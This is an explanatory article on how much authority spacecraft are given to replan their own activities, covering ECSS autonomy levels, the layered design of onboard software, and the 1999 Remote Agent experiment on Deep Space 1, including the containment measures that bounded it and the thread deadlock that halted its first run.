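# Onboard replanning authority in autonomous spacecraft

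## Ground commanding and the reasons to move decisions on board

A spacecraft with onboard replanning can change its own plan of activities without waiting for instructions from Earth. Most spacecraft do little of this. Ground controllers decide in advance what the spacecraft will do and when, and the onboard software carries out their plan. A few missions have given the spacecraft more control. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe ran an experimental planning system called Remote Agent in 1999, and the Perseverance rover has rescheduled parts of its own day on Mars since October 2023.

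A spacecraft's replanning authority is the set of changes it may make to its plan without ground approval. The current European standard, *Space segment operability* (2025), comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which the European Space Agency (ESA) writes common rules with national agencies and industry. It uses the wider term on-board autonomy, which it defines as the capability to manage normal or contingency operations without ground intervention "for a given period of time". This autonomy lasts only until the ground can intervene again, and the designer has to decide what the spacecraft may change in the meantime.

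### Building and checking a sequence

Ground planning usually produces a sequence, a list of commands, usually with fixed times, that controllers prepare and check before sending it to the spacecraft. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe the traditional routine for deep-space missions. Scientists and engineers first agree on a mission plan that sets which investigations get time and when. Sequence developers turn the plan into time-ordered commands, ranging from opening a valve to turning the main antenna to Earth. They often run the sequence on a simulation testbed to predict how the spacecraft will respond, and revise it if the predicted response looks wrong. The sequence, dozens or hundreds of commands long, then goes to the spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. An onboard process releases each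 command at its scheduled time. When telemetry comes back, engineers compare it with the prediction.

Every plan and command must satisfy the flight rules, which are written constraints on how a spacecraft is operated. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains that planning tools test a proposed timeline against these rules, and that controllers check the rules again once the timeline has been turned into a command sequence. Lead times can be very long. The Cassini team settled the spacecraft's path around Saturn ten years before the main mission began and drafted the command sequence two years before. The last round of refinement started about 20 weeks before execution.

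A rover team must plan each day's work in a single shift because tomorrow's activities depend on where today's drive ended. In that shift it assesses the rover, picks activities, and writes and reviews the commands. The checks can still be extensive. Before two Perseverance drives in December 2025, engineers ran the commands through a software replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A generative AI model had chosen the waypoints for those drives in place of human route planners, but it did so on the ground, and the rover received its route in the usual way.

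When a sequence uses fixed times, whoever writes it must choose when each activity starts before knowing how long the previous one will take. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a study of the Curiosity rover, describes the standard remedy. Every block of activity includes margin in case the work runs long, followed by a cleanup step in case it exceeds the margin.

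Suppose a rover has to warm its hardware, drive, and then take pictures. Planners assume that the heating and the drive will be slow, add margin to each, and fix the start times of the drive and the pictures accordingly. If either step finishes early, the rover sits idle until the next scheduled start. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) also shows how cautious energy estimates for each step can lead planners to conclude that the rover has run out of energy and drop a final observation that the battery could have supported. But with thinner margins, the drive might still be running when the pictures are due to start, and the later commands would reach a rover in the wrong state.

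In a conference paper of the same title, Gaines, Anderson and colleagues (2016) estimated how much more Curiosity could have done. Over 19 sols (Martian days) at a site named Pahrump Hills, the rover had enough unused energy and idle waking time for about 72 more hours of work on the campaign's objectives. Two other campaigns, of 24 sols each, had room for 62 and 69 hours. Margins account for only part of this. The largest effect came from weekends and from what the team called restricted sols. A sol is some 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's evening report reaches Earth later each day. When it arrives in the middle of the team's night, there is no time to build a new plan for the next Martian morning, and the team avoids commanding anything, especially a drive, that would make its knowledge of the rover out of date. Software that closes the gaps between activities recovers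 the idle minutes, but it cannot study a rock that no scientist has yet seen unless it also has the authority to choose targets.

### Signal delay and gaps in contact

Distance limits how quickly the ground can respond to a spacecraft. A radio signal from the Moon takes 1.27 seconds on average to reach Earth, according to ESA's *Ten things you didn't know about the Moon* (2021), so the round trip averages 2.54 seconds. For Mars, ESA's *Adventures in time (and space)* (2020) gives four to 25 minutes each way, depending on the planet's orbital position. From Saturn, the one-way time varied between 67 and 85 minutes during Cassini's tour, according to NASA's *Quick Facts* on the mission. Even an immediate reply to a Cassini fault report would have reached the spacecraft more than two hours after the fault.

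Perseverance's landing in February 2021 was too short for controllers on Earth to direct. JPL's press kit for the mission gives about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the surface, with the parachute opening at about four minutes, and a one-way signal time of 11 minutes 22 seconds. The first news of entry would therefore reach Earth more than four minutes after touchdown. A command sent back immediately would arrive 22 minutes 44 seconds after entry, about a quarter of an hour after the rover had landed.

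So the spacecraft had to make every decision during the descent by itself, including when to open its parachute and where to land, which nobody could fix beforehand. It timed the parachute using its own calculation of the distance to the target. It also photographed the ground below, worked out its position to within about 40 metres in less than ten seconds, and picked the safest landing spot it could reach, up to 600 metres from where it would otherwise have come down. This authority was narrow, because the software could choose only the timing and location within a procedure that engineers had set.

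In routine operations, gaps in contact usually matter more than signal delay. Pell and colleagues note that Cassini's design called for contact only eight hours a week outside busy periods. Between scheduled passes, a deep-space probe may broadcast a little telemetry, but there is no guarantee that anyone receives it, so the probe generally cannot call for prompt help. Satellites in low Earth orbit have almost no signal delay, yet ESA's controllers contact theirs only once or twice a day because ground stations are few. Solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and the spacecraft, also disrupts the radio link. ECSS requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without contact for a period that each mission sets, and gives ten days plus the longest conjunction as the typical figure for deep space.

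A spacecraft that is out of contact with Earth can follow commands sent in advance, so a gap in contact alone doesn't justify onboard replanning. ESA's controllers routinely send their Mars orbiter, Mars Express, sequences of commands that keep it operating for days or even weeks. Problems arise when something unexpected happens during the gap and the remaining commands no longer suit the situation.

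### Layers that work at different speeds

Spacecraft that can deal with surprises usually divide the job among several pieces of software. The onboard planner, at the top, chooses and schedules activities to meet goals within given constraints. A goal specifies a result but not the exact commands for achieving it. The executive, below the planner, carries out the plan by issuing commands, checking their effects and reacting to failures. Both depend on the state estimate, which is the spacecraft's calculation of its position, motion, orientation and equipment condition. Fault protection runs alongside them, using onboard monitors to trigger preset responses when a measurement crosses a limit. Its last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops its planned work, maintains only minimal functions such as power and communication, and waits for commands from the ground.

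To photograph an asteroid, the planner schedules a turn towards it, a period of steady pointing, and an exposure during that period. The executive commands the turn, confirms that it has finished, holds the pointing and triggers the camera. If no picture results, the executive uses the state estimate to identify the likely cause (the camera may be off or broken, or a sensor may be giving a false reading) and tries a repair or another method. In the design that Pell and colleagues describe, if the executive runs out of remedies, it drops the plan, puts the spacecraft in a stable standby state and requests a new plan. This is replanning, which means producing a changed plan after conditions differ from those the old one assumed. Plan repair is a type of replanning that alters the existing plan step by step instead of building a new one.

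A planner compares many possible arrangements of activities, which can take minutes on a slow flight computer, and a spacecraft that has begun to tumble may not have that long. Preset responses need no search and can act within seconds. An executive works at the pace of single activities, a planner at the pace of hours or days, and the ground more slowly still. The ECSS rules for failures follow the same hierarchy. The spacecraft must deal with each failure at the lowest level that can handle it, for instance by retrying a message on a data bus, and must pass what it cannot handle to the next level up, with the ground as the highest level.

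Other ECSS rules guard against false alarms. A monitor must not react to a single sample of a measurement. Failure detection must be independent of the normal control functions, for example by using different sensors. Autonomous software may use only valid readings, because a gyroscope that has no power, for example, still outputs numbers, but they are random. A wrong state estimate is dangerous because every layer above relies on it, so even a faultless planner will produce a plan that does not fit the spacecraft's actual situation.

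Safe mode is the most cautious response, and under ECSS only the ground can take the spacecraft out of it. The spacecraft aborts its current sequence when it enters safe mode, and the mission loses any activities planned for the days or weeks before controllers restore normal operations. Safe mode is also only suitable when the spacecraft can safely stop what it is doing. During an engine burn to enter orbit, a spacecraft that stops may fly past its planet and be unable to return.

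### What the spacecraft may change

Spacecraft described as "autonomous" differ widely in what they are allowed to change. The most limited authority is over the timing of an activity, as when a rover whose hardware has warmed early starts its drive early. The next level is authority over whether an activity happens at all. Perseverance's planner, for example, runs activities that the ground has marked as optional only if enough time and energy remain. A spacecraft may also be allowed to change the method, as when an executive switches to a backup unit to finish the same task. Authority over the whole plan is a larger step, in which the ground supplies goals and the spacecraft works out the activities and their order. The broadest authority is over the goals themselves, which software would be using if it detected an eruption in its own images and added an observation nobody had requested.

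ECSS grades spacecraft differently, by the functions they have on board for carrying out normal operations.

| Level | Official definition | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | The ground controls normal operations in real time; stored commands serve safety only |
| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | An onboard scheduler stores commands for later release |
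| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | Events trigger operations; the spacecraft runs onboard control procedures |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | The spacecraft replans the mission to meet goals |

An ordinary timed sequence is E2. Starting a drive when the heaters finish, or changing to another procedure after a failure, is E3. Building a new plan for given goals is E4. The scale has no higher level for a spacecraft that sets its own goals. It is also coarse near the top. A rover that may only reschedule or drop activities from a list written on Earth falls between E3 and E4, although it has far less authority than a spacecraft that builds its plan from scratch.

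The E levels do not cover emergencies either. The previous edition, ECSS (2008), had a separate scale for these, with F1 for a spacecraft that could make itself safe after a failure and F2 for one that could also resume its mission. The 2025 revision drops that scale and states its requirements for fault handling directly. A spacecraft can therefore have a low E level for routine operations and still have broad authority in an emergency. Cassini's controllers planned almost everything on the ground, but Pell and colleagues report that for the burn that put the spacecraft into orbit around Saturn, engineers gave the software authority to switch to the backup engine after a shutdown, restart the sequence and recalculate how much speed the spacecraft still had to lose.

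### The cost of too little authority and of too much

A spacecraft with too little authority to replan wastes time, as Curiosity did, or is lost, because some component failures will end a mission before the ground can respond. If it has too much, it may act on an error in its software or its model of the world before anyone has seen the error.

A sequence has one expected course, which controllers can simulate. If the telemetry matches the prediction, they can be fairly confident that all went well. This test does not work for an onboard planner because, as Castano and colleagues point out, small differences in the spacecraft's state can lead to drastically different courses of action, all consistent with what the operators wanted. A planner can also hide a fault by working around it. If a battery weakens, the planner rearranges tasks to suit, so the day's work still gets done and only an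 engineer who inspects the battery data closely will see the decline. Castano and colleagues admit that users' trust is among the most significant barriers to the adoption of onboard planners, and the admission carries more weight because their laboratory builds such planners and wants to fly more of them.

To keep the ground in charge of the software, ECSS requires that controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately and read any value it uses. This is a safeguard for a planner that runs for months, because controllers who dislike one day's decisions can switch it off before the next. It does not help during a seven-minute descent, because signal delay would make the command to switch off arrive too late. The only effective limits then are those that engineers built in and tested beforehand.

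## How Remote Agent divided control of Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies in flight. One of them was Remote Agent, software from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL that could build a plan from goals, carry it out, diagnose failures and replan. It grew out of a 1995 simulation study based on Cassini's arrival at Saturn, in which a prototype had to get the spacecraft into orbit without help from the ground. The team initially developed Remote Agent as part of Deep Space 1's own flight software, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000). In March 1997 the project switched to software from the Mars Pathfinder mission, and Remote Agent became an experiment that would run the spacecraft for six days at most.

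Remote Agent ran on top of the conventional flight software, which still handled real-time work such as holding the probe steady. Remote Agent sent commands to that software and received readings from monitors, which turned raw sensor values into categories such as high, low or nominal. Its four parts were a mission manager, an onboard planner, an executive and a diagnosis system named Livingstone.

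### Choosing goals and building a plan

The mission manager stored goals in a database called the mission profile, which could cover a whole mission. For the experiment, the profile held only two goals. The probe was to spend an hour a day on orbit determination, working out its position from pictures of asteroids, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

When the executive needed a new plan, the mission manager selected the goals for the next period and combined them with the spacecraft's current or expected state. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives two weeks as a typical period. According to Pell and colleagues, the planner did not plan the whole mission at once because the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, and because nobody can predict which equipment will have failed months ahead. Each period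 could also have a resource budget. For example, a rule might require the fuel level at the end of a period to be no more than 10 kg below the level at the start, so that early activities did not use up what later ones needed.

The planner represented the spacecraft as a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing that could change, such as where it pointed or the state of its engine. In *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000) count 18 timelines in the model that flew. Each timeline consisted of blocks called tokens, each representing one activity or steady state.

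Rules linked the tokens. The engine had to be on standby immediately before and after each period of thrust, and the spacecraft had to hold the right direction throughout. Thrust used 2,416 watts, and another rule forbade taking pictures during it. When the planner added a period of thrust, it therefore also had to add a period of constant pointing, which might require a turn beforehand. In this way, a couple of brief goals could grow into a plan of 154 tokens, the size Jónsson and colleagues report.

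The planner needed some information that the model did not contain. For navigation pictures, the planner queried the probe's navigation software, which returned a list of suitable asteroids. The attitude control software, which managed the probe's orientation, supplied the length of each turn. That length depended on the directions the probe pointed before and after the turn, so the planner could get it only after placing the turn between them.

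### Flexible times and backtracking search

A finished plan fixed everything except the start and end times of activities, which it left as ranges. Each timing rule set a minimum and maximum for the difference between two of these times, and together the rules formed a simple temporal network.

Suppose a turn towards an asteroid starts at 10:00 and takes at least 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes of pictures must follow at once and finish by 11:00. The turn can therefore end at any time from 10:20 to 10:45, and the planner passes this whole range to the executive. If a thruster needs a reset and the turn ends at 10:38, the pictures start then and the plan still holds. The plan fails only if the turn is unfinished at 10:45.

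The planner began with an incomplete draft plan containing the goals and the initial state. It then looked for flaws, such as an activity with no place on a timeline or a rule that the draft did not yet satisfy. It picked a flaw, chose a way to resolve it, worked out what that choice implied for the rest of the plan, and moved on to the next flaw. When a choice led to a contradiction, the planner went back to the most recent choice and tried another option, a method called chronological backtracking.

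For example, a plan might need two hours of thrust between 12:00 and 16:00 and an hour of picture-taking between 13:00 and 14:30, with no overlap. If the planner first places the thrust as early as possible, from 12:00 to 14:00, only half an hour remains for the pictures. The planner then undoes that placement and moves the thrust to 14:00, so the pictures fit at 13:00.

Chronological backtracking can be slow because, when an early choice caused the problem, the search may try many combinations of later choices before it returns to that one. The developers wrote rules to steer the search. For instance, when a plan needed the camera ready, the planner first tried inserting a "turning on" activity in the earliest available gap. With such rules, it took 649 search steps to produce the 154-token plan, and the minimum possible was 64% of that. Some rules excluded options entirely, and Jónsson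 and colleagues concede that the planner was then no longer guaranteed to find a plan whenever one existed.

The planner stopped at the first valid plan it found, but generating one still took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor, which ran at 20 or 25 MHz depending on the account. If the asteroid pictures did not all fit into their window, the planner dropped those with the lowest priority.

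### Carrying out the plan

The executive ran one parallel thread for each timeline and turned each activity into commands only when that activity was due. For example, it carried out "Take navigation pictures" as a series of exposures while continuously checking that the camera stayed on. The commands often depended on the spacecraft's current state. To reach a given thrust level from standby, the executive made sure that the engine had power, set the level, waited for confirmation, and then changed the attitude control mode. If the engine was already thrusting, the executive just changed the level.

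The executive treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time. *Remote Agent Demonstration* (Dorais, Kurien and Rajan) gives the example of keeping a device on between two times. A conventional sequence would send one "on" command, whereas the executive kept monitoring the device and, if it went off early, sent whatever commands were needed to turn it back on.

A repair to one device could disrupt another. Deep Space 1 had one set of pivots for aiming its engine and another for turning its solar panels towards the Sun, and both communicated with the computer through the same electronics board. Turning the board off and on might fix a fault in the engine pivots, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. So the recovery system had to account for everything else the plan required at that moment before it acted.

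### Diagnosing faults from a model

Livingstone estimated the condition of the equipment and recommended repairs. Its model listed the possible modes of each component. A power switch's modes, for example, included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. For each mode, the model described in rough terms what the sensors should show. Livingstone observed every command from the executive, predicted the resulting readings, and compared them with the actual ones. If they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted the actual readings.

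Suppose the executive commands the camera off, but the switch's position sensor still reads "on" and the current sensor still shows a current. A single fault in the switch would explain both readings. If the switch had worked, both sensors would have to be faulty, which is less likely. If instead the current has stopped and only the position sensor reads "on", the likeliest explanation is that the position sensor is faulty and the camera is off. In an article by McHale, mission chief engineer Marc Rayman compares this kind of problem to a car's engine warning light, which can mean a fault in the engine or in the sensor that triggers the light.

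This method, called model-based diagnosis, does not need a sensor on every component, because Livingstone can infer the state of one part from its effects on others. Nearly every component also had an "unknown" mode consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could infer a failure that the developers had never described. Bernard and colleagues state that the search covered every possibility within the models, but a wrong model could still produce a wrong diagnosis.

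Livingstone used the same model to find the optimal commands for restoring what the executive needed. It recommended one action at a time and checked the result before recommending the next. Sometimes it could recommend a remedy without identifying the exact fault. In one test case, an error in the probe's orientation showed that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. Switching to a different attitude control mode would compensate in either case.

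### From a stuck switch to a new plan

The team planned to test the whole chain of responses with a camera switch stuck on. Engineers simulated the failure by injecting false readings, which nothing in the data marked as false. The plan called for the camera to turn off at the end of a picture session.

The executive sends the "off" command, and Livingstone reports from the readings that the switch is still on. The executive can retry the command or use an alternate method if the activity's definition includes one. For example, if a valve on the main fuel line sticks, the executive can open a valve on a second line. It can also request a recovery action from Livingstone, which may recommend a reset, another attempt or a switch to backup equipment. None of this changes the plan. The "turn camera off" activity takes longer, and the flexible times absorb the delay if they leave enough room.

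In the test case every attempt fails, and Livingstone diagnoses the switch as permanently stuck. The executive marks the activity as failed and discards the rest of the plan, because later activities may depend on the camera being off. It shuts down the running activities in an orderly way, puts the probe into a safe standby state and requests a new plan. The mission manager supplies the goals, and the planner builds a plan in which the camera stays on. To allow for the power the camera draws, the plan may have to move other activities or turn off less important devices.

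Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe the same order of escalation in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Standby, the last step, differed from safe mode. The flight software did not treat it as a fault, and Remote Agent left it without ground approval as soon as the new plan was ready. Conventional spacecraft generally had to wait for the ground after a fault, except during critical events such as Cassini's burn at Saturn. With Remote Agent, the wait was the 50 to 90 minutes needed for planning. That delay matters little for a probe cruising between planets, but it is too long for a manoeuvre that must be done within minutes.

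### What the ground kept

Bernard and colleagues set out six levels of autonomy, which differ in how much of the work ground controllers do beforehand. The designers did not expect controllers to hand over the whole spacecraft at once.

| Level | Ground prepares | Onboard planner | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real-time commands | Not involved | Not involved |
| 2 | A sequence | Not involved | Executes the sequence |
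| 3 | A complete plan, sent to the executive | Not involved | Executes the plan |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent to the planner as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Executes the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | Completes the plan | Executes the plan |
| 6 | Goals only | Builds the plan | Executes the plan |

Level 2 resembles the E2 grade of the later ECSS scale, and level 6 matches E4. From level 4 upwards, the planner's authority depended on how much detail ground controllers wrote into the mission profile. They could specify a critical activity step by step and leave the rest of the week open. Even at level 6, some goals came from the onboard navigation software, which chose the asteroids and set the direction and level of thrust. The planner fitted these requests into the schedule.

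Pell and colleagues describe a fuller design than the one that flew, but the flight version kept three ways for ground controllers to intervene, including changing the goals. In the full design, a change to the goals normally took effect from the next planning period. To apply it sooner, controllers had to order the executive to drop its plan, go to standby and replan.

Ground controllers could also send low-level commands, either directly or in a file for the executive to run. The planner had no information about the file's contents, so controllers had to make sure the commands did not conflict with the plan. For example, if they ordered a fast turn to shake loose a jammed solar panel while the spacecraft was photographing an asteroid, the picture would be lost.

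Third, controllers could correct a diagnosis. Once Remote Agent had declared a device failed, only a message from the ground could return it to use, even if the device had started working again. If controllers wrongly declared a broken device healthy, the executive would try to use it and Livingstone would diagnose the failure again, which would waste time but do little other harm. The full design also let controllers declare a working device unusable, for example to save an ageing data recorder for an important observation.

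These interventions were hard to time. Even controllers with a copy of the current plan could not predict the spacecraft's exact state, because the plan's times were flexible. Pell and colleagues call this "a fundamental cultural change" in how people operate spacecraft. In their example, new attitude control settings slow the probe's turns. If the settings arrived while a plan was running, a turn could overrun its time limit and the plan would fail. Their solution was to send such a change as a goal, so the planner could schedule it and allow for its effects.

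### Limits set by the project

Remote Agent controlled only the probe's ion engine, camera, navigation activities, attitude control and some of its power switches. Its turns had to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. During the experiment, it could turn the probe only to point the main antenna at Earth, which was also the attitude for thrusting, or to point the camera at an asteroid. Livingstone's model included some switches that Remote Agent did not command. If the power system entered a state that the experiment did not cover, Livingstone could request an end to the experiment.

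The team originally planned two runs. The first, meant to build the project's confidence, would last 12 hours. Ground controllers would make the plan, which corresponds to level 3, and the executive and Livingstone would carry it out without using the ion engine. The run would include asteroid pictures, a simulated sensor failure and a low-level command to flip a switch.

The second run would last six days, at level 6, and cover two planning periods. The planner would build a first plan that included taking pictures and thrusting, and ground controllers would change the goals for the second period while that plan was running. Then the camera switch would stick, forcing a replan. Engineers would later remove the simulated fault, and ground controllers would tell Livingstone that the switch worked again. The last plan would include a communication failure on the data bus and the stuck thruster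 valve.

In March 1999, two months before the flight, the project reviewed the six-day plan and set two new limits. Remote Agent was not to turn the camera off, because engineers were worried about the thermal effects, and it could run the ion engine for only about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter that July. The six-day plan broke both limits, because it called for turning the camera off three times, not counting the failed attempt, and running the engine for about four days in total.

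The team replaced it with a two-day version that kept the simulated failures and reduced the thrust. They did not rely on the planner to obey the ban on turning the camera off, and instead left the simulated switch fault active throughout so that Remote Agent could never do so. Bernard and colleagues add that the software modelled the camera's switch commands but did not issue them. The run could therefore test the response to a stuck switch, but not whether Remote Agent could safely turn off a working camera.

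### Containing the agent

All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a small program called the RAX manager (RAX stood for Remote Agent Experiment). The manager was part of the flight software and was already on board at launch. It accepted a start command, a stop command for a normal finish and an abort command for emergencies. When Remote Agent was not running, the manager discarded messages addressed to Remote Agent, so the other programs did not need to track whether the experiment was on. To end a run, the manager first cut off Remote Agent's communication and then stopped the program. According to Nayak and colleagues, this tight control was an important factor in convincing the project team that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

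Either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. During the long turns to photograph asteroids, the main antenna pointed away from Earth, so only fault protection could have acted at once.

With that command in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways for Remote Agent to harm the spacecraft, by using too much of the computer's capacity or by issuing a bad command. The project limited it to 32 of the probe's 128 megabytes of memory and 45% of the processor's time. It also ran at a very low priority, below the program that executed ordinary sequences. To check these limits, engineers had Remote Agent run a script that consumed memory, processor time and telemetry capacity.

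The main protection against bad commands was the planner's model, which contained the flight rules for the activities it covered. The planner used these rules to build the plan, so an error in the model could have produced a bad plan that the planner accepted as valid. The team therefore added checks outside the planner. Automated tools compared the commands with the flight rules, and specialists in each spacecraft system reviewed records of the expected scenarios. But a plan that Remote Agent built after an unexpected failure would run before any specialist could review it.

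Fault protection remained active while Remote Agent ran. Engineers set Remote Agent to react at slightly lower thresholds than fault protection, which gave it the first chance to deal with a problem. If Remote Agent did not succeed quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

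## What happened when Remote Agent flew in May 1999

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 on 17 and 18 May 1999, and again for about six hours on 21 May. The software handled all four simulated faults that engineers had prepared. Real problems also arose, and one stopped the first run.

### A week lost before the start

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, beginning on 10 May. Rayman (1999) describes the preparations in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. By 4 May, controllers had changed the main flight software to work with Remote Agent. On 6 May they began sending the Remote Agent files, which would take many hours at about 1 kilobit per second. During the transfer, fault protection detected a problem and put the probe into its safe standby configuration. A Deep Space Network transmission had just been interrupted, but nine days later Rayman still could not say whether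 the two events were connected. Remote Agent was not yet running, so its decisions played no part.

Controllers returned the probe to normal cruise by the following afternoon, but the switch to standby had deleted the software change, so they had to send and install it again. Nayak and colleagues report that the full recovery took the Deep Space 1 team about a week of work. The team also had to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, so the project took back the third week of the experiment, leaving only the week of 17 May.

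The project dropped the 12-hour confidence-building run to make room for the two-day run, so Remote Agent would start with onboard planning. Nayak and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the project already trusted the software. A tight schedule explains the decision at least as well, since there might not have been time for both runs and the two-day run covered more of what the project wanted to test.

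### A plan that took a different route

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the two-day run had started. The planner began building its first plan, and the team followed its progress on a graph of search depth against the number of steps taken. A search that never backtracks appears as a straight diagonal. In a ground test the day before, under what the team believed were identical conditions, the line had stayed close to that diagonal. In flight, the line bent away from it because the planner was backtracking much more often.

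The team had reason to worry, because in the last months of ground testing the planner had sometimes backtracked for so long that it ran out of time without producing a plan. This time it produced a valid plan. The team later traced the difference to the file that listed asteroids for the navigation pictures. The spacecraft's copy did not match the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

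The planner passed this unintended test without help. Bernard and colleagues argue that although this combination of pictures was new to the planner, ground tests had covered how it planned each picture individually. They also admit that their unease on Monday was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy". The mismatch also exposed a weakness on the ground. The team used an identical copy of the planner on Earth to predict what the onboard one would do, and the prediction failed because the two copies had different inputs.

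The first simulated fault, the stuck camera switch, came next. The executive tried several more times to turn the camera off, then abandoned the plan, and the planner produced one that left the camera on. The second plan was under way by 8:15 p.m., when Rayman wrote that evening's log entry. During the night, while out of contact with Earth, Remote Agent turned the probe to each of its target asteroids and took the pictures. It then turned the probe to the thrusting direction and started the ion engine.

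### The missing command

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when it should have. The executive had stopped issuing any commands sometime in the early morning. Other parts of Remote Agent were still sending signals that showed they were running.

The probe was in no danger, mainly because the failure left it doing what it was already doing. The conventional flight software still kept the probe oriented with its main antenna towards Earth, and a radio signal took only about 13.5 minutes for the round trip. Rayman reports that when Remote Agent turned the engine on, it also issued a back-up command to turn it off, and this command ended the thrust without the blocked executive. If the executive had stopped a few hours earlier, while the probe was taking asteroid pictures, controllers could not have queried the software until the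 probe turned back towards Earth.

Because there was no emergency, the team left Remote Agent running while they investigated. Its telemetry included the messages its parts exchanged, and from these the team quickly determined that it had not crashed, abandoned the plan (which would have led to a request for a new one), or simply failed to send a single command. The team then used the executive's low-level command interface to request more detail, taking care to send nothing that might alter the evidence.

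Controllers ended the run after they had this information. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of a JPL status report, puts the command at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday. By late that afternoon the team had found the error in the executive's code.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from three weeks later, gives the software much of the credit for this diagnosis and states that Remote Agent itself provided all the clues. The telemetry and the command interface made the work fast, but people noticed the missing command, chose the questions and interpreted the answers. Livingstone modelled only the spacecraft's equipment, so it could not have reasoned about a mistake in the executive's code.

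### Two threads waiting for each other

The executive's parallel threads were streams of instructions that took turns on one processor. The system could interrupt a thread between two steps to let another run. On Tuesday two of these threads deadlocked, meaning each was waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reconstructs how this happened. A shared counter went up by one whenever a signal for the first thread arrived, and the thread stored the count from its last check. After each round of work, it compared the two numbers. If they differed, a signal had arrived while it was busy, so it did another round and then sent a signal to the second thread. If they were equal, it waited for the next signal.

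A signal could wake the thread only if the thread was already asleep, so a signal that arrived in the short gap after the thread compared the numbers and before it went to sleep had no effect. The timeline below uses invented counts to show the order of events.

| Moment | Thread A | Thread B | Shared counter / A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the numbers, finds them equal and is about to sleep | Waits for its turn | 5 / 5 |
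| 2 | Loses the processor before it can sleep | Sends A a signal | 6 / 5 |
| 3 | Still has no processor time | Needs a signal from A to continue, and goes to sleep | 6 / 5 |
| 4 | Resumes where it left off and goes to sleep | Asleep | 6 / 5 |
| 5 | Asleep until B sends a signal | Asleep until A sends a signal | 6 / 5 |

If B had sent its signal slightly earlier, A would have found the numbers unequal and carried on, and if B had sent it slightly later, the signal would have woken A. This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which thread acts first. The usual fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that the system may not interrupt. If the comparison and the move to sleep had been inside one critical section, no signal could have arrived between them. The executive's code had no critical section at this point, although Havelund and colleagues had found the same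 kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier.

The timing that triggered the deadlock was rare. According to Nayak and colleagues, the two threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. The deadlock occurred within the first day in space.

Ron Garret, one of the executive's developers, later explained the missing protection in *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview with Bell. The executive had its own programming language, which Garret had designed so that code written purely in it could not deadlock. A programmer who could not get a certain result that way used a lower-level function from Lisp, the underlying language, and so bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself for never telling the programmer that this was forbidden. His explanation fits the error, but his memory of other details is unreliable. For instance, he recalls a signal delay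 of an hour, and he remembers the team reviving the stuck run and letting it continue, but according to records from 1999, controllers stopped it.

### A new scenario without the patch

The team estimated that the first run had met 70% of the experiment's objectives. On Tuesday night it wrote a patch for the deadlock and a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both on a ground simulator. This took about ten hours. On Wednesday it presented them to the Deep Space 1 project, which accepted the scenario and refused the patch.

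The project chose not to use the patch because it had not been tested enough. Given how the software had behaved on the ground, the project also judged a second deadlock very unlikely in only six hours. That estimate was weaker than it looked, because nothing in the same ground record had pointed to Tuesday's failure. But the decision could be justified without it. The team now knew what the deadlock looked like, had seen the probe come through one unharmed, and had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it happened again. The patch altered the code that carried out every plan, and a mistake there could have caused a failure that the team had never seen.

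The refusal also followed an existing policy. Since January, a board had weighed each proposed correction against the testing it would require, and had rejected six of the last ten. Instead of fixing a known bug, the board usually left it in place and chose scenarios that would not trigger it.

The new scenario was less risky than the patch, though both had only one night of testing. It changed only the goals and the simulated faults, and engineers had built Remote Agent to accept new goals. Nayak told JPL that without onboard planning, the ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. The quick approval of the scenario impressed Nayak and colleagues more than the refusal of the patch surprised them.

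### The run on 21 May

The second run began on Friday morning with three simulated faults remaining. In the first, an electronics unit stopped responding, and Remote Agent restored it by reactivation. Then a sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly identified the sensor, not the device it measured, as the faulty part. Finally, a thruster valve appeared to be stuck closed, and Remote Agent switched to another attitude control mode.

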